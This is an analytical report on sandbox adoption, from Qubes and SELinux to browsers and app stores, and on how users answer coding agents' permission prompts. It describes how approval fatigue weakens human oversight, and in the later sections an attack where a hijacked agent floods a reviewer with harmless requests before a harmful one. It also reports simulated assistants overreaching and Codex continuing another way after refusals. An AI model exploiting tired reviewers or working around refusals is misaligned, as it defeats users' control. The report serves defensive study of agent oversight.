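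SecureDrop Workstation does all of this on one computer that runs Qubes. According to SecureDrop, journalists read messages in something like an ordinary chat program, and each document opens in a disposable virtual machine with no internet connection and no access to other submissions. On the old offline computer, an attacker who exploited a flaw in a document viewer could reach the other files. A virtual machine isolates documents from the internet less securely than a computer that is never connected, but it takes far less work to use properly and is easier to keep up to date.

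Engineers at the *Guardian* set all of this up for the journalists. They wrote scripts that created the virtual machines and installed the software, and they added a right-click menu item so that users wouldn't have to open a terminal. The engineers, rather than the journalists, faced what McMahon calls a "sharp learning curve". SecureDrop could also be stricter than ordinary Qubes because journalists use the workstation for one fairly narrow job. SecureDrop's *Managing clipboard access* explains that copying between qubes is off by default, which someone who used Qubes for everything would find hard to live with.

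Work on usability continued after SecureDrop Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024. Its developer, Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025), made usability and reliability its main focus for the following year. The foundation added support for thousands of printers, removed a component that regularly caused trouble during updates, simplified installation and began rewriting the journalists' app from scratch.

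### Sandboxes that developers have to write

Operating systems also let developers confine their own programs. Linux has seccomp, which lets a program give up system calls, the requests it can make to the kernel. The developer decides which of several hundred calls the program needs. OpenBSD, a Unix-like system, has a simpler tool called Pledge, which groups calls into broad promises, one of which covers the 69 calls behind ordinary input and output. A companion tool, Unveil, limits which folders a program can see. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, has Capsicum, a form of capability isolation. A program opens the files and connections it needs, then enters a mode in which it can't open any others by name.

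In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of nearly every package on four systems for calls to these tools. They also checked which processes ran in a sandbox just after a fresh installation started.

| System | Packages that use a sandbox directly | Packages that depend on one that does | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
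| Debian (Linux) | 0.68% | 17.0% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora (Linux) | 0.62% | 37.3% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 1.48% | 24.7% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 0.14% | 45.2% | 3 of 47 |

The dependency figures make sandboxing look more common than it is. A program counts if it relies on a sandboxed one for a small part of its work, such as opening a remote connection, even if the rest runs unconfined. The figures for direct use understate sandboxing, because they give a browser and an obscure game the same weight. They are also slightly distorted, since 97 of Debian's 406 sandboxed packages are versions of Firefox.

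The evidence is mixed on whether developers favor the tools that need the least code. The developer of gmid, a small server, needed 549 lines to sandbox it with seccomp, 96 with Pledge and Unveil, and 28 with Capsicum. Yet FreeBSD, which has Capsicum, comes last in the table. Line counts also miss some of the work. In seccomp and Capsicum, any program that a sandboxed program starts inherits its limits, so gmid's developer had to split the server in two before other scripts could run properly. OpenBSD doesn't pass on the limits this way, which spares developers the redesign, but its approach would be a poor model for coding agents because they do much of their work by starting other programs.

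In OpenBSD, nearly all the processes that start with the system are sandboxed, but fewer than 2% of add-on packages use the sandboxing tools Pledge or Unveil. Both groups of developers have the same tools, but the project maintains most of the start-up programs itself and can decide to sandbox them. The packages mostly come from outside developers who also have to support other systems.

Even developers who want a sandbox can find it hard to write a good one. Alhindi and Hallett gave seven people with seccomp experience an hour each to sandbox a 115-line program that checked a remote server and kept a log. Six produced a working sandbox, but no two were alike. They added between 19 and 298 lines of code and allowed between 9 and 27 system calls. The longest version came from a developer who wanted it to work on different kinds of processor.

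Two of the six working sandboxes were much too permissive. Both developers had recorded the system calls their programs made and then allowed all of them, including those needed only at startup. An attacker who took over either program could still have read files and started new processes. One developer had ChatGPT write the rules from the recorded calls. A current model would probably write better rules, but the developer would still have to recognise bad ones. The other developer wrote the rules by hand and wasn't confident in the result, but thought it was "good enough".

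The researchers acknowledge that seven people are too few to show how common these mistakes are. But the participants were specialists working on a tiny program, and a large application would surely be harder.

Alhindi and Hallett also recall that Chromium's developers wanted a more flexible version of seccomp for their browser in 2011. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, objected, "People come up with cool ideas every day, and nobody actually uses them". He has been right about the great majority of packages, but Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSH did adopt seccomp, so an enormous number of people now rely on it without knowing it exists.

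### Policies that users have to write

SELinux and AppArmor confine Linux programs without requiring changes to their code. SELinux labels programs and files, and its rules specify which labels may interact. AppArmor's rules list file paths, which people generally find easier to read. Administrators sometimes turn SELinux off because they can't work out why it has blocked something.

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, compared both with their own system, FBAC-LSM, in which the user picks a description such as "Web Browser" and the software fills in most of the rules. Thirty-nine people, from beginners to security professionals, tried to confine the Opera browser with each tool. The participants didn't know who had created FBAC-LSM. They rated each tool on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, where a score below 50 generally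 indicates serious usability problems.

| Tool | Usability score | Participants whose policy took effect | Participants whose policy took effect and let Opera run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SELinux | 34.6 | 7 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| AppArmor | 54.9 | 25 of 38 | 14 of 38 |
| FBAC-LSM | 70.2 | 35 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

With SELinux, only about one participant in ten ended up with a working confined browser. Seven of the SELinux virtual machines wouldn't start again afterwards, apparently because of rules participants had written. Some participants left the policy in a mode that only records violations, probably without realising that it protected nothing.

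The participants also had to confine a game that was a Trojan horse. AppArmor watches a program run and then asks the user to allow or deny each action it took. Of those who got an AppArmor policy working, 74% allowed the game to read the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords. Some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. This made AppArmor the quickest of the three tools, at an average of 29 minutes, so a faster tool isn't always better designed.

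With the same operating system and the same users, FBAC-LSM's better way of writing rules raised the success rate to 87%, from 10% or 37% with the rival tools. Its inventors ran the test, and the rival tools were versions from around 2009, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The result is fairly direct evidence that the right design can remove a lot of friction. FBAC-LSM still didn't come into wide use, and most Linux users have never heard of it.

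SELinux, meanwhile, became very common because other people write the rules for its users. On an ordinary Linux desktop, the standard policy restricts system services but not most of the programs a user starts, so the user rarely notices it. Android has enforced SELinux rules throughout the system since version 5.0 in 2014. Google and the phone makers write those rules, so SELinux now runs on billions of phones whose owners have never seen them, even though it scored 34.6 with people who had to configure it.

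Schreuders and colleagues also describe a 2006 study of Polaris, the Windows package whose developers had reported that most people in their pilot were unaware of it most of the time. DeWitt and Kuljis had 10 people carry out a set of tasks with Polaris, and the average usability score was 44.2. This makes the developers' account look too optimistic, though the two results may both be right if Polaris was easy to ignore in daily work but awkward once people had to operate its security features.

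### Why Java gave up its Security Manager

The first version of Java, released in 1996, included the Security Manager. It was originally meant to confine applets, small programs that a browser downloaded and ran inside web pages. When code tried to do something sensitive, such as open a file, the Security Manager checked the whole chain of calls that had led to the attempt. Normally, every piece of code in the chain needed permission. If an application was allowed to read a file but used a library that wasn't, the attempt failed.

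Java's maintainers proposed retiring the Security Manager in 2021, in JEP 411, for several reasons. Browsers no longer ran applets, and hardly anyone used the Security Manager to protect programs on servers. It was off by default, and a company that turned it on had to list every permission its application and its libraries needed, because there was no way to restrict only a few operations. The checks also slowed programs down. The maintainers had to account for the Security Manager whenever they added features to Java, although few people benefited from it. They recommended containers and the operating system's protections instead, and permanently disabled the Security Manager in Java 24, released in March 2025.

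Difficulty of use explains much of this history. The all-or-nothing permission list is especially relevant to agents, because a sandbox that needs a complete description of the work in advance suits a coding agent badly. But the Security Manager also lost its original purpose when applets disappeared, which had little to do with how hard it was to configure. The work of maintaining it mattered too. A vendor that keeps an unpopular sandbox has to test every new feature against it, and may eventually decide the effort would do more good elsewhere.

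### Browsers and phones

Web browsers constantly run code from strangers, and they confine it without asking users to do anything. Since its launch in 2008, Chrome has run the code that displays web pages in a sandbox, where it can't read the user's files. If someone attaches a photograph to an email, a more trusted part of the browser shows the file picker, much as Polaris did, and the page gets only that photograph.

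Google added a stronger protection to Chrome in 2018, after researchers had shown that processor flaws could let one program read another's data from memory. The protection, called site isolation, gives each site its own process. Before that, pages from different sites could share a process, so a malicious page might have been able to steal data from a bank's page. Google turned site isolation on for nearly all desktop users and reported that it raised Chrome's total memory use by about 10–13%.

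On desktops this overhead was probably tolerable, because people notice a slow computer but not an extra process. Phones have less memory, so the version Google chose for Android in 2019 isolated only sites where users log in with a password, and only on phones with enough memory. This reduced the overhead to 3–5%. Google gave up some protection to keep the overhead low, and it made that decision for everyone. If users had been given the same choice in a settings menu, most would presumably have kept the default.

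Phone apps have worked under similar limits from the start. Android gives each app its own Linux user account, so one app can't read another's private files. The iPhone confines each app to its own storage area. Apps can still exchange photos and documents through menus and file pickers that the system controls. Users notice these limits mainly when an app asks for permission to use things such as the camera or their location.

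Both successful sandboxes were easier to introduce than a desktop sandbox is. Web pages and phone apps had never been free to search a user's disk, so nobody lost a working feature. Coding agents, by contrast, run compilers, package managers and scripts that people wrote assuming they could use the whole account, so a new boundary breaks things that used to work.

### App stores on the Mac and on Linux

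The Mac allows a rare comparison between compulsory and optional use of the same sandbox. Since 2012, Apple has required apps in the Mac App Store to use it, but developers who sell apps from a website can leave it out. *State of the Sandbox*, a 2019 study by Blochberger and colleagues, compared apps from inside and outside the store and found sandboxing much rarer outside. Both groups had the same operating system and tools, and they must have shared many users.

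The comparison exaggerates how much Apple's rule changes behaviour, because developers can choose where to sell. Apps that work badly in a sandbox tend to end up outside the store. In 2014, the software company Panic took its web editor Coda out of the store after struggling to make it fit the sandbox. Users then got the same unconfined editor from Panic's website. A web editor opens whole project folders and connects to remote servers, so its difficulties are probably a better guide to coding agents than those of a calculator or a game.

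Linux app stores sandbox applications by default but allow many exceptions. Flatpak and Snap are two systems for distributing desktop applications. In both, a file states what each application may use, and the person who packages the application usually writes it. Dunlap and colleagues studied 283 applications available in both systems. About 90% of the Snap versions ran in a sandbox they couldn't tamper with, compared with 58% of the Flatpak versions. An application that may write anywhere in the user's home folder can often change its own restrictions, so its sandbox offers little real protection.

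Dunlap and colleagues found signs that packagers tried to grant only what each application needed, but the packagers often disagreed about what that was. One version of an application might have broad access to files while the other had none. Part of the difference may be because Canonical, which runs the Snap store, reviews requests for the most powerful permissions. As with seccomp, knowledgeable people can disagree about what the same program should be allowed to do.

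### Which features go with wide use

The table below scores these systems on four features. The scores are judgements, and some could reasonably go another way.

| System | On by default | Who configures it | Does the user see the boundary? | How cheaply work crosses it | Use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qubes OS as a main desktop | Yes, once installed | The user | Constantly | Extra steps for text and files; graphics work often fails | Probably tens of thousands of people |
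| SecureDrop Workstation | Yes | Its developers and newsroom engineers | Sometimes | Cheaply for its one job | A specialist tool for newsrooms |
| Seccomp and Capsicum | No | The program's developer | Rarely | The developer may have to redesign the program | Under 1% of packages |
| Pledge and Unveil in OpenBSD's own programs | Yes | The OpenBSD project | Rarely | Cheaply | Nearly every process at start-up |
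| SELinux with the user's own rules | No | The user or administrator | Yes, when something fails | With difficulty | Rare |
| SELinux on Android | Yes | Google and phone makers | No | At no effort to the user | Billions of phones |
| Java's Security Manager | No | The administrator | Yes, when something fails | Every library may need permission | Disabled in 2025 |
| Browsers | Yes | The browser's maker | Rarely | Cheaply, through a file picker | Billions of people |
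| Phone apps | Yes | The system's maker and the developer | At permission prompts | Cheaply, through menus and pickers | Billions of people |
| Mac App Store apps | Yes, by rule | The developer | Sometimes | Cheaply for single files, badly for some tools | Standard in the store |
| Mac apps from elsewhere | No | The developer | Rarely | The same, if the developer uses the sandbox | Much rarer |
| Flatpak and Snap | Yes | The packager | Sometimes | Cheaply if the packager allows it | Over a million people on Flathub alone |

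All the isolation systems in very wide use are on by default, and someone other than the user does most of the configuration. Few people use systems that require them to write the rules or change operating systems. This fits the view that isolation can be built in and go unnoticed. It also fits a modest version of the friction view, in which people go without isolation when it takes effort on their part and they can easily decline it.

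The table can't show which feature led to wide use, because the features tend to occur together. A company that turns a sandbox on for everyone also has to configure it and make it tolerable to use. Wide use also doesn't prove that a sandbox protects well, as the loosely confined Flatpak applications show.

Above all, the owners of the big platforms could impose sandboxing. Apple could require iPhone apps to run in a sandbox, and developers had to comply or lose iPhone customers. Google could change how Chrome worked overnight through an automatic update. The two closest comparisons both suggest that this power matters a great deal. Apple offers the same sandbox to Mac apps inside and outside its store, and OpenBSD offers its own sandbox to both its built-in programs and the packages people add. In both cases, sandboxing is normal where someone can require it and much less common elsewhere.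 Differences in effort may explain some of the gap, since outside developers often have more complicated programs or more systems to support. But the low use of Capsicum suggests that needing only a little code isn't enough to persuade them to adopt a sandbox.

Platform owners' power to compel isolation also has limits. Apple couldn't keep Coda in its store, and Google cut back site isolation on phones because of the memory it used. Platform owners also took some care in choosing what to impose. If Apple had made every iPhone app as awkward to use as a qube, many people might have bought a different phone. Low friction and the power to compel therefore probably supported each other, and few historical cases have one without the other.

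The makers of coding agents have some of this power because they choose their products' default settings, but they have less than Apple had over the iPhone. A developer whose agent can't run the tests can install a competitor's in a few minutes and keep the same laptop, files and projects. Employers that control their staff's computers have more power, as do vendors that run the agent on their own machines.

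## What people do when an agent asks for permission

Most agent sandboxes still ask the user before a command reaches outside them, and the user can approve with one click. Their protection therefore depends partly on how often people refuse requests they should refuse. Researchers studied similar prompts on Windows and Android long before agents existed, and in 2026 several studies looked at agents directly.

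### Prompts on Windows and Android

Windows Vista gave administrators ordinary rights for everyday work and full rights that a program could use only after the user approved a prompt. The screen switched to a protected mode during the prompt so that malware couldn't imitate it. In *User Account Control* (2008), Microsoft's Fathi reported that administrators approved 89% of these prompts in Vista and 91% after its first service pack. He worried that they were answering out of habit.

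In one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts that showed where a file came from and highlighted verified publishers, 83% could explain them. But people who can explain a prompt may still approve a malicious program.

Windows Vista's permission prompts seem to have had more effect on software developers than on users. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008, largely because developers stopped requiring administrator rights that their programs didn't need. Windows itself still produced about 40% of the prompts. For Windows 7, Microsoft planned to cut unnecessary prompts so that people could spot the important ones.

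In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a lab install applications on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. At the time, Android listed an application's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, and 42% of the lab group didn't know the list existed.

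Many of those who did look at the permission request would have misunderstood it. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an application charge their credit card as chose the right answer.

Three of the lab participants said they used to read the permissions but had stopped. About 90% of applications showed a warning, so most of the warnings they read were probably routine. Still, a fifth of the lab participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might be enough to protect everyone else if they wrote reviews. That could plausibly work for an application with a million users, but not for an agent's request to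 run one command on one laptop, which nobody else will review.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company thinks this suggests that many people click through by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate is not enough to establish it.

Suppose that one request in 500 is harmful. A perfectly careful user would refuse only that one and approve 99.8% of requests, while a user who never read anything would approve 100%. Refusals unrelated to danger, such as when a user wants the agent to try another method, would easily hide that difference of 0.2 percentage points. The same goes for the 89% and 91% on Windows. To tell whether people are paying attention, one needs to know the share of *harmful* requests they refuse.

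Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. They may review plans more carefully because plans come up less often and are written in terms of the user's own project, and because a bad plan will waste their time. However, plans probably also deserve rejection far more often than commands do, so the difference doesn't prove that people neglect the commands.

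The settings people choose are better evidence of how much they dislike prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python or Node. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can read the SSH key or delete the home folder as easily as a shell command can. People who wrote such a rule may not have realized that it approves anything the agent writes in that language.

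A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of the bypass sessions were presumably still protected because they ran inside containers, as Anthropic's documentation advises.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each step. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but a poor way to catch theft, because a program can send out a key before the user can react.

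### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic also ran an experiment that directly measured whether people approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran either way.

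The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Two of these four numbers can be calculated from the totals that Anthropic gives. The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do a bit better if they saw only the requests that a reviewer had let through, since they would have fewer to read.

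The testers also got worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue. The harmlessness of most requests doesn't easily explain the drop, since every command in the comparison was dangerous. Another possible explanation is that testers who clicked quickly reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

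Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, so it had a strong reason to want this result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or passwords at risk, and some may have correctly assumed that nothing bad could happen there. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The published results also don't include how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so readers can't tell whether the few who refused had recognised the danger or just refused commands more often in general.

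These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if developers rejected three times as many clearly dangerous commands on their own machines, they would still approve about six in ten.

The commands in the experiment were also easy cases. In the example of the poisoned dependency, the prompt would have shown an ordinary install command for a library the project really needed. A developer who read every word would have been right to approve it on the information available. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, found a similar problem with the work that agents hand back. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects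 varied a lot. More attention wouldn't have helped them much unless they had also known where to look.

### Developers who know the risks

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%). This order is unfortunate for sandboxing because stolen secrets leave through the network connection.

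Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were only slightly more careful when approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to explain it. Careless approval could also lead to incidents that people then remember. The survey doesn't support the idea that knowing about incidents makes people check prompts properly. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without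 close review for six of the seven types of action.

Developers reported all of this about themselves, and they may differ in what they mean by "close review". Those who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without scrutiny. They may simply be more careful people, but a diff also gives them something specific to check, which most permission prompts don't.

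### How isolation changes the answers

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle an agent's requests. They then surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because people were reporting on their own carelessness. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

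About 98% of respondents said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People probably mean these rules sincerely, but the tester experiment suggests that many would not notice when a request broke them. Read-only access is also less safe than it sounds, as the stolen SSH key case shows.

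In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests there. This is often rational. For example, a developer whose agent works in a disposable virtual machine with nothing valuable inside can let it delete anything.

When a sandbox lets routine commands run without prompts, users are asked mainly about actions that cross its boundary. Someone who relaxes because the agent is in a sandbox will also be relaxed when asked to let data out of it. Their sense of safety is justified for most of what the agent does, but not for the few actions they are asked to approve. Nobody seems to have tested whether people really approve more dangerous requests when they know a sandbox is on. A fairly inexpensive way to settle this would be to run a version of Anthropic's experiment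 in which half the testers are told they are working in a sandbox and all of them are asked to approve an unsafe connection.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences. Someone who has clicked "allow" 40 times may want the agent to have that access, or may have been tired and trying to meet a deadline. The warning applies to the permission predictor of Wu, Yang and colleagues, which learns what users want from their earlier answers. If it were trained on answers given late in a long session, it would learn to approve nearly everything.

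### Letting people set rules in advance

People who answer permission requests badly in the middle of a task might do better if they decide beforehand, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

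Yan compared three designs:

- Under case-by-case approval, participants answered a prompt for every action.
- Under model review, a model let eight harmless or necessary actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. It never blocked anything itself.
- Under personal rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

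| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including setting rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Case-by-case approval | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Personal rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, personal rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between personal rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by having rules was too small to be sure of.

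The personal rules did little because participants set most of them, 114 of 140, to "ask". When prompted, participants approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. They had approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules.

"Ask" made some sense for spending money, since the assistant had to pay for a ride to the airport but nobody wanted it to buy everything. It made much less sense for private information. Every action of that kind was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action, although participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule. Only 10 of 35 chose "never". If all 35 had, the rules would have blocked about 54% of the overreach instead of 40%.

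It isn't clear why people approved more when they had written the rules themselves, and the study wasn't designed to find out. Part of the reason is that anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category, so the prompts went disproportionately to people who were more willing to approve. But that can't explain why fewer actions were blocked overall. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like taking a precaution, so the prompt seemed less worrying. The study recruited some participants in the personal-rules group later than the others, but the result was much the same without them. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

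The study is rather encouraging about permission prompts in general. Under case-by-case approval, people allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were clearly reading and thinking. They also distinguished between kinds of overreach. Thirty of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which was unrequested but harmless, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

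These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because their task was easier. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third were requests they might want to refuse. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad shell command among possibly dozens of good ones, which is much closer to a real coding session. The simulated day also involved no real money or messages, and 60% is still a weak defence for someone's bank records.

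### When a sandbox asks at the edge

A sandbox that removes most prompts should make people's answers to the rest somewhat better, because they tire less. The tester experiment suggests this improvement is limited, since people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people refuse more overreach either. A sandbox with few prompts saves time, but its designers can't rely on users to be alert when one appears.

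The effect on protection is easy to estimate. In the adoption condition, r is the share of harm that isolation prevents. For a sandbox that asks at the edge,

r = s + e·a

where s is the share of harm that the boundary stops without asking anyone, e is the share that leads to a permission prompt first, and a is the share of those harmful requests that the user refuses. The rest of the harm goes through access that the user has already granted.

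In an invented example, s is 0.5 and e is 0.3. If the sandbox refused every request at the edge, r would be 0.8, as in the earlier example. If it instead asks users who refuse 13.6% of harmful requests, r is about 0.54. The convenient sandbox, which cost $0.53 a task, then prevents $0.54 of harm a task and is barely worth having. If tired users refuse only 5%, r falls to about 0.52 and the sandbox costs more than the harm it prevents.

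| What happens at the edge | Harmful requests stopped | r | Harm prevented per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A tired user answers | 5% | 0.52 | $0.52 |
| An average tester answers | 13.6% | 0.54 | $0.54 |
| An automatic reviewer answers | 89% | 0.77 | $0.77 |
| The sandbox always refuses | 100% | 0.80 | $0.80 |

Always refusing blocks legitimate work. If each blocked task costs $10, always refusing beats an average human answer in this example only if the additional tasks it blocks are less than about 2.6% of all tasks. An automatic reviewer gets most of the benefit without that cost if it does as well on requests at the edge as it did on the commands in Anthropic's test, but nobody has shown that it does.

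An attacker can also exploit tired users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear down a human reviewer, or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A hijacked agent could make 50 pointless requests before the harmful one. A sandbox that handles routine requests without prompting the user makes this harder, but the agent can still trigger prompts by trying new domains. Limiting the number of requests per session, and refusing any beyond that limit, would help.

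A single mistake can also become permanent when the prompt offers to remember the answer. If a tired developer permanently approves a domain, every later session can send data there. A cautious vendor could make approvals for new domains expire with the session, but the agent would then have to ask again in the next one.

Permission prompts are more useful when a sandbox enforces the user's refusals. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one participant refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. If a user refuses access to a domain at a sandbox's proxy, the proxy blocks that domain whatever command the agent tries next.

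Sandboxes could also use better permission prompts. People in Yan's study were best at refusing a public post, whose consequences are easy to picture. When a prompt names an unfamiliar domain, the developer has to work out what might be sent there and who would receive it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and the Singapore Consensus cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or high-impact actions should be referred to a person. On the evidence so far, a sandbox could reasonably require people's approval before the agent publishes something or spends their money, but it shouldn't require them to judge whether a shell command is safe.

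## How many people sandbox their agents, and why the rest do not

Most people approve even dangerous commands, so much of the protection has to come from the sandbox, which works only when it is on. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many agent users have one on. The most direct evidence is a small survey that Prasakis ran to plan SideKernel, a sandbox for Macs. Larger studies cover related habits. Vendors could probably count sandboxed sessions fairly exactly, but they don't seem to have released the numbers.

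### Where 68 agent users dropped out

Prasakis received 80 responses, 68 of them from people who use coding agents. Of these users, 26 (38%) currently used an isolation environment for their agents, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never used one. The 35 could tick more than one reason for never having used one.

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People, of 35 |
| :- | :- |
| Never considered it | 21 |
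| Not aware of any good options | 11 |
| Benefit doesn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandboxing is sufficient | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Based on these answers, friction can explain at most 20 of the 42 people without a sandbox: the nine who thought it wasn't worth the effort, the four who found it too difficult, and all seven who gave one up. The number is lower if anyone chose both of the first two reasons. Six of the seven former users said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Of the 42, 21 had never considered a sandbox. The 11 who knew of no good options are hard to classify, because some may have searched and disliked what they found, while others may never have looked.

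Friction can't affect people who have never thought of using a sandbox. Of the 68 people, 21 ticked "never considered it". If the other 47 had all thought about a sandbox at some point, then 14 of them never tried one, seven tried one and stopped, and 26 still used one. About four in five of those who tried a sandbox kept it, so whatever annoyed them usually wasn't enough to make them stop.

By a rough estimate, if the 21 had considered a sandbox and then behaved like the other 47, about 12 of them would now use one, and use in this group would rise from 38% to 55%. If friction vanished and all 20 people whose choice it might explain started using a sandbox, use would rise to 68%. Both estimates are generous, because people who thought of a sandbox without prompting were presumably more concerned about security than those who didn't, and some of the 20 would probably have found another reason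 to go without. Still, the answers don't fit well with the idea that nearly everyone without a sandbox has considered and rejected one, or with the idea that telling people about sandboxes would be enough.

Prasakis also asked the 33 current and former users what had gone wrong. Eight had to set up their shell, tools and logins from scratch, and eight had trouble with ports and networking. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Five complained about the initial installation, five about managing several sandboxes, and four about speed. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Respondents said they wanted sandboxes that were "nearly invisible" and a way to save a working setup as a template.

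The sample is far from typical. Prasakis recruited through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at Georgia Tech, and 23 of the 68 participants worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore thinks that real use is probably well below 38%. Security specialists are also more likely than others to have thought about sandboxes, so the share of ordinary developers who have never considered one is probably higher than in this sample. Even a random sample of this size would leave a range of about 28% to 50% for sandbox use.

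### What the larger samples measure

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, about 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 20% logged or audited its actions. The survey had no separate figure for sandboxes. "Restricting access" could mean anything from using a virtual machine to forbidding the agent to open one folder, so the 53% can't be compared with Prasakis's 38%.

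About 68% of these developers were very or extremely concerned that agents would leak secrets, and 64% that agents had excessive permissions. Yet Wu and colleagues tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard and found no significant association in any of them. Together with Prasakis's result, this suggests that many people know an agent can do harm but haven't thought of using a sandbox. A button labelled "run this in a sandbox" might help them much more than further warnings about stolen keys.

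Ninety people answered two of the open questions that Wu and colleagues asked. When asked what would make people give agents more autonomy, 32% mentioned limits such as permissions, security safeguards and protection for sensitive data. Only 12% mentioned such limits when asked for the one thing they would fix or add, and most wanted the agent to get its work right. The second question allowed only one change, which may explain part of the gap, but limits don't seem to be what people think of first.

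Security concerns may also be keeping fewer developers from using agents. In a May survey by Stack Overflow (2026), 44% strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% the year before. The share of developers using agents rose from 31% to 59% over roughly the same period, according to figures that Wu and colleagues cite. The later surveys were smaller and may have reached different people. If the trend is real, many developers who used to avoid agents now use them, but there is no evidence in these figures that isolation reassured them.

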